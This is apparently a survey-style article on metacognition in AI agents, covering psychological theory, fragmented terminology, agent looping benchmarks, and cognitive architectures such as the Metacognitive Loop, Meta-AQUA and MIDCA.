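# Metacognition in artificial agents: competing theories, terms and designs, and whether they can be unified

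## What metacognition is and why agents might need it

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and regulation of its own cognitive processes. A student who realises that she hasn't understood a page and rereads it is using metacognition. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1970s to study how children and adults manage their own memory and learning. Since the 1980s, builders of artificial agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) have tried to give their systems a similar ability. They expect an agent that can detect and correct faults in its own reasoning to need less help and cope better when conditions change. They disagree about what the ability consists of and how to build it.

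One example of such a fault comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, in a task where the agent has to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Jev, a fast model that scores the available actions and picks one without writing out its reasoning. Working alone, Jev put the tomato in the microwave uncooled, then examined the microwave, opened it, closed it and examined it again. It reached the limit of 100 steps without finishing. A second agent added a counter to Jev that recorded how often the agent had taken each action in each observed situation. When Jev proposed examining the closed microwave for the third time, the counter triggered a handover to a large language model for two steps. The language model opened the microwave and took the tomato out. Jev then resumed and completed the task at step 34.

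The improvement depended on what happened after the repetition was detected. Jev alone finished 39% of the tasks on MapReader, a benchmark of navigation and retrieval. Forbidding the repeated action and leaving Jev to pick another raised this to 62%, and handing over to a language model raised it to about 99%. Timing seems to matter too. When the language model stepped in at random moments, about as often in total, the agent finished only 74% of the tasks. However, the model took one action at a time when it stepped in at random and up to two when repetition triggered it, so the length of the help may explain some of the difference.

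Agents that run on language models alone have the same trouble. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated call to a tool, with the same arguments, that returns the same result and so adds no information. Across six models, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so the gap does not measure the harm done by loops alone. Some designers now build in a response to loops. *VLAA-GUI* (2026), a system that operates a computer through its screen, includes a "Loop Breaker". When an action repeatedly has no visible effect, the Loop Breaker makes the agent switch to another kind of action, such as clicking a menu instead of using a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen comes back three times without progress, the agent must change its whole strategy, for example by editing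 a file with code instead of searching through menus.

### Flavell's components

Much of the basic vocabulary comes from a 1979 article by the developmental psychologist John Flavell. *Metacognitive knowledge* is what people know or believe about their own thinking. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of knowing that you understand how to solve an equation for x. This knowledge can be about the thinker ("I forget names"), the task ("unrelated words are harder to learn than a story") or the methods available ("testing myself works better than rereading").

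*Metacognitive experiences* are the conscious thoughts and feelings that accompany mental work. The standard example is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot recall a word but feels sure of knowing it. *Metacognitive strategies* are ways of managing one's own thinking, such as inventing a mnemonic for a list or checking whether a result is plausible before relying on it.

The components work in a cycle, which Oh and Gobet (2025) write out as an algorithm in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*. A task and a goal call up relevant knowledge. The thinker feels some difficulty, uses that knowledge to interpret the feeling, and picks a strategy. The outcome produces new experiences, which may add to the stored knowledge or revise it. Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue might stop searching for it and describe the thing instead, and might learn over the years that this usually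 works better than straining to remember. Oh and Gobet point out that Flavell's theory leaves gaps that a programmer has to fill. For instance, it does not specify where experiences from earlier cycles are kept, and without such a memory a system cannot recognise that it has repeatedly failed in the same way.

Metacognitive experiences, as Flavell defines them, are conscious, which makes the concept difficult to apply to machines. Nolte and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a functional definition that doesn't require a system to feel anything. They define a metacognitive experience as an internally generated model of the system's own processes or states that the system can access and inspect.

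### Two levels and two flows of information

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into an object level, which works on the task, and a meta-level, which contains a running model of the object level. Many later systems follow this scheme. The names come from mathematics and philosophy, where a metalanguage is a language for talking about another language.

*Monitoring* carries information about the object level up to the meta-level. *Control* runs the other way and changes what the object level does by starting, continuing or ending an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking tells the speaker nothing about the other end, and control likewise yields no information by itself. The relation is also lopsided, because the object level has no model of the meta-level. Two department chairmen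 who discuss their departments exchange information, but neither counts as a meta-level because neither is above the other.

In this scheme, a student revising for an exam decides how well each item must be learned, studies it, judges how well they have learned it, and moves on once that judgement reaches the target. The judgement can be badly wrong. In an experiment described in the 1990 chapter, Nelson and Leonesio told people to study each item until they were sure they could recall it, but those people later recalled 49% of the items. Either they overrated their learning or they stopped before they were really sure. Nelson and Narens conclude that even distorted monitoring deserves study, because people act on it.

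In the tomato case, Jev's choice of actions is the object level, the tally of repeated actions is the monitoring, and the handover to the language model is the control.

### How monitoring and control come apart

Nelson and Narens treat monitoring and control as logically independent, so a mechanism could have one without the other. A "spylike" mechanism has information about a system but cannot affect it, while a mechanism without feedback acts on a system but receives no information back.

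There is some evidence from stroke patients that monitoring and control can fail separately in people. In *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients*, Zortea, de Jou and de Salles (2019) had 20 patients learn word pairs, rate how likely they were to remember each one, take a test, and then restudy some of the pairs at their own pace. Two patients rated their memory accurately but did not use the ratings to guide their study; they spent longer on the pairs they had judged easier. Two others used their ratings to guide their study time, as healthy people do, but the ratings predicted their recall poorly. Only two patients showed each pattern, and one of those with accurate ratings scored low on one of the study's two measures of accuracy.

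In *The neural system of metacognition accompanying decision-making in the prefrontal cortex*, healthy volunteers solved Sudoku problems and judged the motion of dots, with a chance to decide again. Each person's skill at sensing uncertainty was similar in both tasks (a consistency of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), but their improvement from deciding again, the measure of control, showed almost no consistency (0.03). The tasks may explain some of that difference, since a second look can help more with one kind of problem than with another.

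Artificial agents can register a failure and continue anyway. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "I am giving up" at turn 71 of a task and then stayed in its loop, restating the same intention. Chen and colleagues also found repetition in Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. When they deleted the record of its latest tool call from its history, the model repeated the call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept, so the record clearly affects whether it repeats the call. Even with its full history, however, the model looped in 29.0% of whole-task runs. Refusing repeated calls and returning the earlier result did not stop the model from proposing them, which it still did in about 70% of tasks. The model may often have failed to detect the repetition, in which case the fault lies in monitoring, and control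 had nothing to act on.

Conversely, it is easy to build a program that regulates its own processing without any information about how that processing went. For example, a program might send every answer through a second check, whether the first attempt was near certain or a guess. This wastes computation on easy questions and gives hard ones no extra checking.

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 language models for this kind of indiscriminate policy by asking them, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. A model whose control depends on its monitoring should withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so by 39.4 percentage points. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli reads their behaviour as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would behave identically,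 and the test can't distinguish the two because it records only the decision. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers on five tasks, although all its answers on four of them were correct. Cacioli treats this apparent control without monitoring as an anomaly, perhaps a general caution brought on by the model's long written reasoning.

### Cognitive architectures and language-model agents

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support a whole mind or agent across different tasks. Two long-lived examples, Soar and ACT-R, match if-then rules against the contents of a working memory and act on rules that fit. Some researchers build architectures to test theories of the human mind, and others to make capable machines. About a third of these systems have some form of metacognition, according to a 2020 survey by Kotseruba and Tsotsos. Because designers lay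 out the memories and processes explicitly, an outsider can usually identify the part that does the monitoring.

A language-model agent replaces most of that machinery with a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A surrounding program sends the model a goal, a list of tools and the history so far, and the model writes the next action, such as a command to run or a file to open. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. When the history is too long for the model to take in at once, the program shortens it, often by having the model write a summary. This removes part of the agent's main record of what it has done. With summaries in place of the full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of Chen and colleagues' tasks, nearly twice the earlier rate.

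### Autonomy and adaptability as measurable claims

Nolte and colleagues list autonomy and adaptability among the benefits that have drawn researchers to metacognition. Both words are vague enough to describe almost any success, so they need definitions precise enough that an experiment could disprove a claimed benefit.

*Autonomy* here means finishing tasks without outside correction. An experimenter can measure it as the share of tasks an agent completes without intervention, or as the number of interventions per task. Either measure depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the language model in the tomato case is part of the agent, the agent recovered by itself; if not, Jev needed outside help. Autonomy also depends on detecting trouble early enough. In a cooking game where mistakes can be permanent, GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action, but only 83 when it took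 over only after Jev repeated itself. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev.

*Adaptability* means keeping up performance, or regaining it, after conditions change. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports a strict version from Fleig-Goldstein, in which the system must maintain its performance by changing strategy when the constraints of a task change. The old strategy must be one that would have made performance worse, and the change of strategy must leave observable signs. A direct test would be to alter the rules partway through a task and measure how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover. Running the same test on a copy of the agent without its metacognitive part would show whether that part is responsible for the adaptability.

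Most available measures are narrower. *TIDE* (2026) computes a loop ratio, the share of all actions that an agent spends repeating a cycle it has just completed without progress. A first return to an earlier state does not count, since exploring often involves doubling back. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), which has models navigate between Wikipedia pages, reports how often a model that has entered a loop still recovers. On tasks of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of cases, but Kimi K2 recovered from 29% of its loops and Llama from 17%, a difference that counting loops alone would miss. Fewer loops need not mean more success. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. In all these tests, the agent's own method fails while the task stays the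 same, which is an easier condition than a change in the rules.

### Four positions

Builders of agents have taken four main positions on what metacognition is. One is that it requires a separate level that monitors and corrects the reasoning used for the task. Another is that a single reasoning process is enough if it can also reason about its own states. A third is that metacognition means choosing which computations to perform, with the agent weighing how much it expects further thinking to improve its decision against the time and computation required. The most recent is that metacognition is a learned ability, which neural networks acquire or strengthen through training without a designer specifying its parts.

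## How the vocabulary became fragmented

Supporters of these four positions often use the same words for different things, which makes it hard to tell where they actually disagree. Psychologists had this problem first. Brown, Bransford and colleagues (1982), in *Learning, Remembering, and Understanding*, called metacognition "a monster of obscure parentage" with many heads, and named two problems with the term. First, it is often hard to say which part of a mental activity is cognition and which part is cognition about cognition. Reviews of reading research had begun to count adjusting one's reading speed or picking out the main ideas as metacognitive skills, but psychologists had previously called these strategies. Second, the word covered both what people know about their own thinking and how they regulate it. The knowledge is fairly stable and people can usually state it, though it is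 often wrong. Regulation varies with the task, and people can't always describe it. So even leading researchers tended to answer "it depends" when asked whether metacognition is conscious or whether it develops late in childhood.

The difference is visible in a study that Brown and colleagues describe, in which DeLoache, Sugarman and Brown (1981) watched children aged 24 to 42 months put together a set of nesting cups. Children of all these ages tried to correct a cup that didn't fit. Those under 30 months often pressed down harder or took the whole stack apart and started again, while older children might open the stack at the right place and insert the cup there. So two-year-olds regulate their problem solving, although psychologists at the time believed that the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts came much later. A program that retries a failed step likewise has metacognition if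 regulation is enough, but not if the definition also requires reflection.

Builders of artificial agents adopted the word "metacognition" with its existing ambiguities and added new ones. In a passage that Nolte and colleagues quote, Michael Cox and Anita Raja wrote in 2011 that "no consensus exists as to its definition". They complained that some authors used "introspection" and others "reflection" for the same concept, and that "metareasoning" could mean either a process or the object of that process. Cox and Raja edited a collection of twenty papers on metareasoning. According to the *Review of Metareasoning*, they wrote a short manifesto with a simple general model so that the contributors could relate their work to it.

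### What a search of 5,689 records found

Nolte and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on the vocabulary. They reviewed cognitive architectures that keep a record of their own thinking and asked 20 questions about each, including what its designers call the technique.

The lack of an agreed name made the papers hard to find in the first place. The reviewers searched for "metacognition" or "metareasoning", combined with a form of "monitor" or "trace" and with a phrase such as "cognitive architecture". Sixteen academic databases returned 5,689 records. A script removed 369 duplicates, and five people divided up the rest, which took them about eight months. To qualify, a paper had to describe a concrete technique by which an architecture monitors and models its own processes while it runs, keeps the results in order of time and uses them to perform better. In the end 101 reports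 on 35 architectures qualified. (Totals of 36 and 37 also appear in the review, and some of its percentages take 37 as their base.)

Nolte and colleagues listed the most specific terms they could find for each architecture's record. "Trace" appears for 21 of the 35 architectures. Soar's designers use "episodic memory", CLARION's use "monitoring buffer", and those of FAtiMA, a system for characters in video games, use "autobiographical memory". Other terms include "operational history" and "mental sensation". Some designers use several terms. For example, the papers on the CARINA architecture contain "self-model", "performance profile" and "ReasoningTrace".

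Designers who share the word "trace" use it for different kinds of records. Kennedy and Sloman built a system that defends itself against tampering, and its trace lists every rule the program checked or applied. Metacat, which solves analogies between strings of letters, records only the few dozen events, out of hundreds, that it rates as important. Meta-AQUA, a program that tries to understand stories, stores a graph that links mental states to the processes that produced them. The graph can show, for example, that running out of fuel led to an inference, which led to the conclusion that the tank needed filling earlier. A repair method that follows these causal links would not work on a plain list of rules.

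The figure of 21 out of 35 probably overstates how common "trace" is, because it was one of the search terms. The search could also have missed papers that use only "introspection" or "self-reflection", so the true variety of terms may well be greater than the review found. The reviewers noticed that "episode" and "meta-representation" were common only towards the end of the screening, too late to search for them. One person screened each record, though the group discussed doubtful cases, and one of the five reviewers examined 77 of the reports in depth. Someone else might have chosen different terms as the most specific.

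The review covers publications only up to 2023 and includes almost no neural networks. Only one architecture keeps its record purely as the numerical states of a learning system, without explicit symbols. The findings therefore can't show how language model researchers use the same words.

### Three kinds of confusion

"Metareasoning" is the most troublesome case of one word with several meanings. Researchers who draw on decision theory use it for choosing which computations to perform and when to stop. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025), it means drawing conclusions about one's own abilities from memory, self-observation and the comments of others. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) uses the name "Meta-Reasoning Agent" for a controller that directs a language-model agent. The controller looks up earlier results, writes itself notes and then chooses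 the agent's next step. In ISAAC, a program that reads short science fiction stories, the "metareasoning representation" is the stored record of what happened while the program was reading.

The meaning of "introspection" has also shifted. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes older work on "introspective reasoning", in which a system monitors its performance and refines its reasoning process when that process proves inadequate. In that work, the term covers both monitoring and control. In research on language models, introspection usually means that a model can monitor and report its internal states, whether or not it changes anything as a result.

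"Self-awareness" is used even more loosely. The designers of BICA, a family of architectures modelled partly on the brain, wanted self-awareness so that their systems could work with people, and they gave the systems mental states labelled "I-Now" and "I-Past". Liu and colleagues use the same word for a language model's grasp of what it can and can't do, which would help it ask for assistance at the right time. A system could do this using a table of its past success rates, without representing an "I".

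"Meta-learning" often appears beside "metareasoning" and is easily confused with it. Metareasoning concerns how to spend effort within a task, while meta-learning concerns how a system gets better at learning from one task to the next. A system can meta-learn without doing any monitoring, because its designers may simply have trained it on many related tasks.

The opposite confusion arises when several terms mean the same thing. An agent's record of its own reasoning has many names, so a designer who searches for "reasoning trace" may never find work on "operational history". Some of the separate terms are justified, though, because their meanings only overlap. Soar's episodic memory stores snapshots of its working memory, which provide a record of its reasoning as a by-product. Calling this memory a "reasoning trace" would lose information about how Soar works.

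In other cases researchers borrow a word from psychology and drop part of its meaning. Nolte and colleagues removed conscious feeling from "metacognitive experience" when they redefined it for machines. "Episodic memory" in psychology is a person's memory of events they lived through, which they can mentally revisit, but in an architecture it can be a searchable store of past states. Meta-AQUA's developers deny that their program has an episodic memory, yet its traces meet the reviewers' requirement for an episodic record. Narrowing a term is harmless when authors say what they have removed, as Nolte and colleagues do. But a reader who assumes that the missing part is still there may credit a database with something like recollection.

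### The same confusions in research on language models

Liu and colleagues date the interest in metacognition for language models to about 2023 and find no clear definition since. Papers often apply the word to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its answer, but Li and colleagues reserve it for the ability to judge one's own competence from internal representations. These abilities are different because a model can revise its own answer exactly as it would revise someone else's, by reading the text, without any information about how it produced that text.

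Zeng and colleagues use "meta-reasoning" in yet another sense, to mean instructing a model to judge whether a solution is correct, find the faulty steps and explain the errors. If someone else wrote the solution, the model is reasoning about their reasoning, not its own.

Researchers have also coined many new names for similar things. Lu and colleagues define "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Lv and colleagues define "metacognitive reasoning" as assessing whether a model knows something. Both terms concern whether a model knows something, though the first names a belief and the second an act of assessment. Bilal and colleagues use "metathinking" to mean a combination of self-reflection, assessment and control of thinking, which is close to what psychologists already called metacognition.

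Control is the part of the psychological meaning that most often disappears. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes the field as the study of systems that can monitor themselves "and/or" regulate resources, so a system with only one of the two abilities would qualify. The approaches listed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) include asking a model how confident it is and extracting signs of confidence from its hidden states, the numbers inside the network. A model could do well on both without acting on its confidence.

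Tests of metacognition can also fail to isolate a model's knowledge of itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the standard definition of metacognition, cognition about one's own cognition, and tests for it through stated confidence. A model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. Such confidence may be useful to a reader, but it seems to reflect the question's general difficulty more than any knowledge the model has of itself.

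"Reasoning trace" is perhaps the most misleading term for anyone who moves between the two literatures. In a cognitive architecture, it is the program's record of the steps it took. In a language model, it is the text the model writes as it works toward an answer. Nolte and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that this text faithfully records the process that produced the answer. An engineer who debugs a language-model agent by reading such a trace, as one would with Meta-AQUA, may therefore look for the fault in the wrong place.

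### A translation of the main terms

"None" in the table marks a term with no exact equivalent in the language of monitoring, control and stored records.

| Term | Where it occurs | Nearest equivalent | What the translation misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Cognitive architectures | Time-ordered record of what the reasoning did | Little, though the contents and detail vary widely |
| Reasoning trace | Language models | None | It is text written before an answer, and may not match the process behind the answer |
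| Episodic memory | Soar | Time-ordered record | It holds snapshots of working memory and leaves out some internal steps |
| Self-model | CARINA | Representation of the system's own processes | The term covers both records of reasoning and profiles of performance |
| Metacognitive experience | Psychology | None | A warning signal can do a similar job without any conscious feeling |
| Introspective reasoning | Older AI research | Monitoring and control together | Little |
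| Introspection | Language models | Monitoring | The model also has to report what it finds |
| Reflection | Language models | None | The model may examine only its finished answer |
| Metareasoning | Decision theory | Choosing which computations to perform | Little, but other fields use the word more broadly |
| Metacognitive confidence | Language models | Belief that one knows something | The belief may be strong even when the claim is false |
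| Meta-learning | Machine learning | None | It concerns improvement across tasks and may involve no self-monitoring |
| Self-awareness | Both literatures | None | Meanings run from having a "self" to knowing one's limits |

### Why the terms never converged

One cause is that designers borrow directly from psychology instead of from each other. According to their own papers, only about a third of the 28 named architectures build on the principles, algorithms and representations of earlier designs. The share falls to 16.2% (6 of 37) when the count includes unnamed architectures and leaves out four whose predecessors had no metacognition. Psychology offers several theories, so designers who draw on it independently adopt different terms. They also disagree about anatomy. BICA's designers place the record of past thoughts in the counterpart of the hippocampus and of visual areas outside the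 primary visual cortex, while the designers of ACNF and D20 place it in the prefrontal cortex. The fragmented vocabulary probably also limits borrowing, since a team can't build on earlier systems that it can't find using its own terms.

Researchers also work in communities that pay little attention to one another. Nolte and colleagues found "metareasoning" mainly in papers on logic, whereas papers on architectures tend to refer vaguely to "metacognitive monitoring and control". Software engineers have their own terms for recording and analysing what a program did, such as "tracing" and "log analysis". Research on minds is similarly divided. The philosopher Proust (2019) writes that researchers on animal metacognition rarely consider work on children or the brain, and that only some developmental psychologists take animal studies into account. She adds that researchers often put their preference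 for one term over another ahead of understanding each other.

Terms could still converge if designers published enough detail for others to see when two names refer to the same mechanism, but many don't. Only about 40% of the architectures have a published schema or concrete description of how they represent the record, and only a minority have public code. ACNF has an informal vocabulary for describing its processing, and CRAM, an architecture for robots, has a formal one. Both cover events, states, goals and decisions, but Nolte and colleagues could not compare them because they could not find ACNF's definitions.

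Even when one architecture borrows a method directly from another, it can be unclear how the method works in its new setting. MIDCA, an architecture with separate cycles for thinking and for thinking about thinking, uses Meta-AQUA's method for explaining its own failures. That method matches patterns against a graph, but MIDCA stores its traces as lists or ordered dictionaries, and the reviewers found no account of how the designers made the two compatible.

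Opinions differ on why the descriptions are so thin. Gordon and colleagues argued in 2011 that researchers concentrate on algorithms and neglect representation, but Nolte and colleagues found the algorithms poorly described as well. The review included only one paper on the REM architecture, and from it they learned little more than that REM would use a trace to diagnose failures. They suspect that designers focus on presenting whole architectures and leave too little room to explain individual components.

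## A separate level that watches and corrects the first

Designers of cognitive architectures most often put metacognition in a separate level, above the processes that work on the task. The idea behind this, as Perlis (2008) expresses it in *There's no me in meta*, is that "meta" suggests examining something from a vantage point that takes it in as a whole.

Engineers can add a separate level to an agent that already works. The counter in the tomato case used only Jev's choices and the situations in which Jev made them, so it required no change to how Jev scores actions. GPME, a later version of the Metacognitive Loop described below, is an external meta-level for architectures that have no metacognition of their own.

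A separate level is also easier to inspect, because an engineer can look up which fault it detected and which correction it chose. Nolte and colleagues report that even experts often find these systems' traces very hard to understand, which reduces this advantage in practice.

Separation can protect the monitor too. If an attacker damages the rules an agent reasons with, and the agent uses the same rules to check itself, it may not detect the damage. A separate monitor can keep its own record of how the agent normally behaves. Catriona Kennedy, who built agents that defend their own programs, argued in 2003 that the monitoring component should be unchangeable. In her view, even the object level should have no influence over the traces recorded about it.

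Finally, a separate level can run while the object level works, so it can interrupt a planner that is stuck in an endless search and won't check whether the search is worthwhile.

These advantages require computing time. Cox and Raja warn in *Metareasoning* that meta-level control could also interfere with the agent's performance in the world, so designers have to identify when it is needed.

### Ground, object and meta-level

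Nelson and Narens had two levels, and Cox and Raja add a third below them. This *ground level* is the environment and the agent's actions in it. The object level perceives the ground level, reasons about it and selects actions. The meta-level does metareasoning, which means it monitors and controls the object level's reasoning, just as the object level perceives the ground level and acts on it.

Nolte and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has planned to wash the laundry and hang it out to dry. The washing and hanging happen at the ground level, and the planning happens at the object level. When the forecast changes from sun to rain, the robot could plan the whole day again. But if it has kept a trace of its planning, its meta-level can find the decisions that relied on the old forecast and reopen only those.

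Monitoring and control can each be elaborate or minimal in this scheme. Cox and Raja describe a planner that always has a current best plan and must repeatedly choose whether to improve it or carry it out. It can make that choice without perceiving the ground level. Meta-AQUA, at the other extreme, monitors in detail how it understands stories but does not act in the world.

The scheme is broad enough to cover programs that nobody calls metacognitive. In a chess program, making moves is the ground level, evaluating possible sequences of moves is the object level, and a routine that decides which sequences to search more deeply counts as a meta-level. Fitting the scheme is therefore weak evidence that a system has any special ability. The information the meta-level receives and what it can do with that information matter more, and the three best-documented systems differ greatly in both.

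### The Metacognitive Loop

The Metacognitive Loop (MCL) is a response to brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail in conditions their designers did not plan for. Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, argue that an agent should notice when something is wrong, assess the anomaly and guide a solution into place. Schmill, Oates and colleagues, in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, observe that people can often easily see that a system is failing while the system itself carries on. They attribute this to people's explicit expectations of what the system should be doing, and MCL gives a program expectations of this kind.

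MCL is a module that engineers attach to a "host", such as a robot. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) describes its cycle as "note; assess; guide; repeat".

In the *note* step, MCL compares what should have happened with what did. The host supplies an expectation for each action, for instance that "go to location X" will put the robot at X within ten seconds. It also supplies sensor readings, including the time and the robot's position. If ten seconds pass and the robot is somewhere else, MCL registers an anomaly.

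In the *assess* step, MCL looks for the cause. It has three linked networks of concepts, which cover signs of trouble, kinds of failure and possible responses. The late arrival might match a general sign such as "an action took too long", which is linked to failures such as a blocked path or a faulty sensor. Because MCL cannot observe the cause directly, it treats the networks as a set of yes-or-no variables connected by probabilities (a Bayesian network) and calculates how likely each failure is, given the signs.

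In the *guide* step, MCL chooses the response with the highest expected utility, which depends on how likely the response is to repair the failure and how much it costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching X is worth 100 points. Trying again costs 5 points and has a 30% chance of working, while recalibrating the sensors costs 20 points and has a 70% chance. Trying again is worth 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 points and recalibrating is worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 points, so MCL would have the robot recalibrate. MCL then goes back to comparing expectations with results.

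The reasoning goes from a concrete reading to a general kind of failure and back to a concrete response. Working through general kinds of failure is meant to let the same module serve very different hosts, since many problems call for one of a few general responses. *The Metacognitive Loop* lists several, including trying again, asking for help, checking equipment, making small random changes, starting training and giving up. It claims that people rely on such a list all the time and that programmers can build it into machines. Researchers have used versions of MCL in robot navigation, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), dialogue with people and an arcade tank game.

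MCL still depends on its host's designers to supply the expectations, and it will not detect a failure that violates none of them. For example, if a robot reaches X on time but has misunderstood why it was sent there, MCL would not detect the misunderstanding.

Cox and colleagues concede that the versions for navigation and reinforcement learning were not strictly metacognitive, because they monitored and corrected behaviour directly instead of beliefs. In terms of the three levels, those versions monitored the ground level. The distinction between levels can be hard to draw, though. In the tomato case, the counter recorded actions that Jev had taken, but it intervened on a choice that Jev had not yet carried out.

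### Meta-AQUA and the empty petrol tank

Meta-AQUA's object-level task is to read short stories and explain why the characters act as they do. When an explanation fails, the program searches the trace of its reasoning for the cause, decides what it needs to learn, and assembles a sequence of learning methods. In *Introspective multistrategy learning*, Cox and Ram (1999) treat that assembly as a planning problem whose goals are changes to the program's knowledge.

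In the story about forgetting to fill a car with petrol, the links in the trace have labels. Running out of petrol *enables* an inference, meaning that it is a prerequisite for the inference. The inference then *results* in the conclusion that the tank needed filling earlier, which is right but comes too late to help.

To diagnose forgetting, Meta-AQUA must represent something that did not happen. An ordinary log records the steps a program took, so a memory it failed to retrieve leaves no entry. Meta-AQUA can give the missing memory its own node and mark it as outside the current set of beliefs. In the petrol story, the memory missing when the tank was low would be the intention to fill it.

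Meta-AQUA then compares the trace with a library of failure patterns. Each pattern includes a small graph, the type of failure it represents, pointers to the probable causes and suitable ways of learning. If the graph matches part of the trace, the pointers identify the suspect parts. Cox and Raja distinguish the trace, which explains how the reasoning happened, from the pattern, which explains why it failed.

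Cox and colleagues illustrate such a pattern with another case of forgetting, in which someone calls a new acquaintance Bill although his name is John. The speaker had stored the right name, but under an index (the label a memory system files an item under) that did not match the cues in the conversation. The pattern therefore identifies the index as the most likely fault and sets the goal of creating one that would have retrieved "John". In the petrol story, the same pattern would point to an intention filed under the wrong cue. The repair would be to file it under "low tank", because searching memory again with the old index would fail again.

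A similar symptom can have a different cause. In a story that Cox and Ram use, Lynn hits a baseball so that it will reach Elvis in left field. If the program's only explanation for hitting is that the hitter wants to cause pain, it will predict that Lynn wants to hurt the ball. The story contradicts this prediction, just as hearing the name "John" contradicts "Bill". But here the program never had the right explanation, so forgetting is not the cause. It needs to learn that people also hit things to move them, and how to tell the two reasons apart. A monitor that detected only the contradiction could not tell whether the program needed a new index or a new explanation.

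Repairing a failure can take several learning methods, and their order can matter. Suppose one method deletes every memory at or below a confidence threshold, while another raises the confidence of useful memories. If deletion comes first, a useful memory at the threshold will be deleted before the second method can raise its confidence. Meta-AQUA uses a planner to put the methods in an order that avoids such conflicts.

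This kind of diagnosis takes far more prepared knowledge than MCL's. Cox and colleagues call Meta-AQUA's approach "knowledge-rich" and MCL's "knowledge light". Someone has to write the failure patterns in advance, although some are general. One covers novel situations, and when it matches, the program tries to widen its existing explanations to fit the new story. Meta-AQUA also receives its stories in a form that a computer can already interpret, so it avoids mistakes from misreading ordinary language.

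### MIDCA's two matching cycles

Cox and colleagues proposed MIDCA because they considered MCL and Meta-AQUA incomplete. MCL had no model of memory, and Meta-AQUA could not act. Neither could answer questions about what it was good at, and neither had a feeling of confidence to indicate whether it was getting close to an answer. Cox and colleagues also objected that existing architectures had been built for narrower functions, with metacognition added later, and they wanted to design for it from the start. This weakens the argument that a meta-level is useful because engineers can add it to any system.

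The object level of MIDCA follows a 1986 account by Donald Norman of how people use computers. Someone who wants a document to look better decides to justify the text, plans which commands to use and carries them out. They then see the page change, interpret the change in light of the plan and judge whether the document looks better. MIDCA turns these steps into a six-phase cycle and repeats it at the meta-level, where it operates on the agent's own reasoning.

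| Phase | Object level | Meta-level |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Take in the state of the world | Take in the latest part of the reasoning trace |
| Interpret | Find and explain anomalies in the world | Find and explain anomalies in the reasoning |
| Evaluate | Check whether goals in the world are met | Check whether goals for the reasoning are met |
| Intend | Choose a goal to pursue | Choose which fault to correct |
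| Plan | Find a sequence of actions | Find a sequence of changes to the reasoning |
| Act | Carry out the actions | Make the changes |

The trace alternates between mental actions, such as planning, and mental states, such as the selected goals and the current plan. Suppose the object level has chosen a goal but its planning phase ends without a plan. The meta-level reads that phase's part of the trace and finds that the expected plan is missing. It then sets a goal to correct the fault, plans a correction and carries it out.

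Cox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correction. The meta-level can manage the object level's work by setting priorities, dividing resources or deciding when to stop thinking and act. It can also change the content of the reasoning, meaning its goals, methods, input or knowledge. For example, a chess player in a losing position might give up on checkmate and aim for a draw, and an agent making no progress by reasoning from basic principles might instead adapt the solution to an earlier problem.

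MIDCA also limits the computation it uses for diagnosis. Statistical models first compare current observations with what is normal. MIDCA starts a more computationally demanding search for an explanation, similar to Meta-AQUA's, only when these models find an anomaly.

But a separate meta-level cannot always interrupt the object level, and MIDCA gives up this advantage. According to Nolte and colleagues, its meta-level does not run in parallel with the object level and examines one phase of reasoning at a time. If a phase never ended, the meta-level would presumably never run.

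### Separate monitors for neural networks

Some designers now build a similar arrangement around neural networks. Shakarian describes a system called NASR that solves Sudoku puzzles. One neural network fills in the grid, another marks the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver replaces them. The second network acts as a monitor, but it examines only the finished grid, without a record of how the first network produced it.

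These systems also show that a monitor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Shakarian cites a theorem that, in systems that assign several labels to an item, even very accurate error detection may not lead to a correction that improves overall accuracy. The detector indicates that an answer is wrong, but the system still has to find the right one. The theorem assumes that the system corrects an error simply by reclassifying the item.

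A weak monitor may be good enough if the correction is strong. EDCIM, a system that turns math problems written in ordinary language into equations, calls a more powerful language model when certain signs of error appear. Only 48.8% of its error signals are correct, yet the whole system is 87.7% accurate. A false alarm triggers an extra call to the stronger model but does not necessarily make the answer wrong.

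### How many architectures use two levels

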